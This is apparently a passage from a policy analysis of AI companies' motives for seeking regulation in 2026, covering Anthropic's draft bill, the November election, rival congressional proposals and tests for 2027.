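Anthropic and OpenAI spent September asking for regulation, which seems strange if companies adopt safeguards to avoid it. The simplest explanation is that their leaders were worried. In June, before the break-ins, Anthropic published ideas for a federal law, and its co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the company wanted the government more involved in controlling AI development. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic wanted to be able to take its foot off the accelerator and use the brake. That wish makes sense for a company that thinks it cannot slow down unless its competitors do too.

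Anthropic later turned its ideas into a draft bill that would bind it as well as its rivals, and shared the draft with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk. A company that only wanted to look responsible would hardly need to give outsiders a duty to report on it. However, some critics told the Los Angeles Times that the September appeals from Anthropic and OpenAI seemed aimed at investors, ahead of both companies' planned share sales, and at the approaching elections.

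The draft also supports a second explanation, that companies want one set of rules. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which is useful to a company that must already comply with rules in California, New York and Illinois. This explanation can be tested, because a developer that mainly wants uniform rules should support a federal law that replaces state laws and lose interest in one that lets states add stricter rules.

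A third explanation is that large companies want to raise their rivals' costs. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the safety campaign this way, and Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" as early as October 2025. The argument depends on costs that do not grow with a company's size. If yearly audits and reports cost every developer $20 million, for example, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.04% for one earning $50 billion.

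This charge only partly fits Anthropic's draft. According to Baker Botts, the June proposals behind it would cover only developers of very large models whose AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or who spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Small start-ups would be exempt, so the burden would fall most heavily on companies just above those limits. The charge is stronger against codifying the accord, which has no such limits. AI Central argues that the signatories would in effect have written the rules in advance, while smaller developers would have to pay to build committees and audit teams from scratch.

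Anthropic probably gained another reason to ask for a law in June, when the government took its models offline, because a law can protect a company from the government as well as bind it. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the draft's precise definition of catastrophic risk because vague terms would let officials use their power arbitrarily. Since Anthropic was asking for this law, it may have had little reason to offer safeguards to avoid it, like OpenAI in 2023.

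One company may have all of these motives at once. The June proposals are good evidence that Anthropic's wish for a law wasn't just a reaction to the break-ins. The details of the draft show that the company also looked after its own interests in deciding what kind of law to ask for.

### After the election

On 3 November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and took the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. AI had much more to do with this result than with the one in 2024. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. But in an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said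 AI was developing too fast.

The year 2026 is a worse test than 2025 of who deserves the credit, because public concern rose along with the threat of regulation and helped to cause it.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they have not agreed on a bill. The main proposals differ most in who could stop a dangerous model:

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model |
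|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan and Obernolte) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents and pay for independent audits | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department | Not its main purpose |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Keep a way to shut their systems down, and report incidents | The homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophes |
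| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists | The ban itself would block release |
| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish plans and accept outside reviews | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two safety bills and won a seat in the House, wants independently verified standards, with fines for companies that violate them. AP reports that legislators still disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws.

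Trump could also veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, compared with only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. The Cato Institute concludes that a narrow, light-touch law is the most likely to pass. Companies would then have much more reason to prepare for the mild duties that the proposals share, such as incident reports and audits, than for a ban.

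AI developers do not appear to have announced any major new safeguard in the month after the election. The clearest new measure came from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive had been called to testify by two committees of Congress. Before he testified in early December, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. Like Nintendo in 1993, it acted just before facing senators. The measure is meant to prevent smuggling, not unsafe AI, and Nvidia might have adopted it even without a hearing. Still, it shows how quickly a company can act when Congress has a specific complaint and has scheduled a hearing on it.

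The other companies' silence is weaker evidence. A month is too short to design an audit programme, many of them had already announced measures in September, and lawyers were advising them to be careful about new promises.

### What each reading predicts for 2027

The most useful events of 2027 would be those that move the threat of regulation and public alarm in different directions.

| Event | If companies would act anyway | If the threat drives them | If alarm drives both |
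|---|---|---|---|
| Trump vetoes an audit law and Congress fails to override him | Developers keep their auditors | Some developers narrow the audits or let contracts lapse | Developers keep their auditors while the alarm lasts |
| A bill advances during a year without serious incidents | Safeguards follow companies' existing plans | Companies adopt the bill's main duties before the vote | Safeguards weaken, and so does support for the bill |
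| A serious break-in happens while Congress is deadlocked | Companies fix what they consider dangerous | Companies do little beyond repairing the fault | Companies across the industry add safeguards within weeks |

A veto would be the best test, since it would lower the federal threat without making anybody less worried about AI. The test would be imperfect because Illinois would still require audits, the EU would still enforce its AI Act, and a company might expect the next president to sign the bill Trump had vetoed. Researchers would learn most from safeguards that none of those governments require, such as OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added safeguards, so if it resumes soon after a veto, any safeguards it has added by then will matter more than the date.

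Companies that signed the accord can also be compared with those that didn't. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies develop AI models, so Congress could regulate them as well as the signatories. If they hire outside auditors in 2027 at about the same time as Google and Meta, signing probably made little difference. Either the threat of a law or the companies' own concerns could then explain why all four hired auditors.
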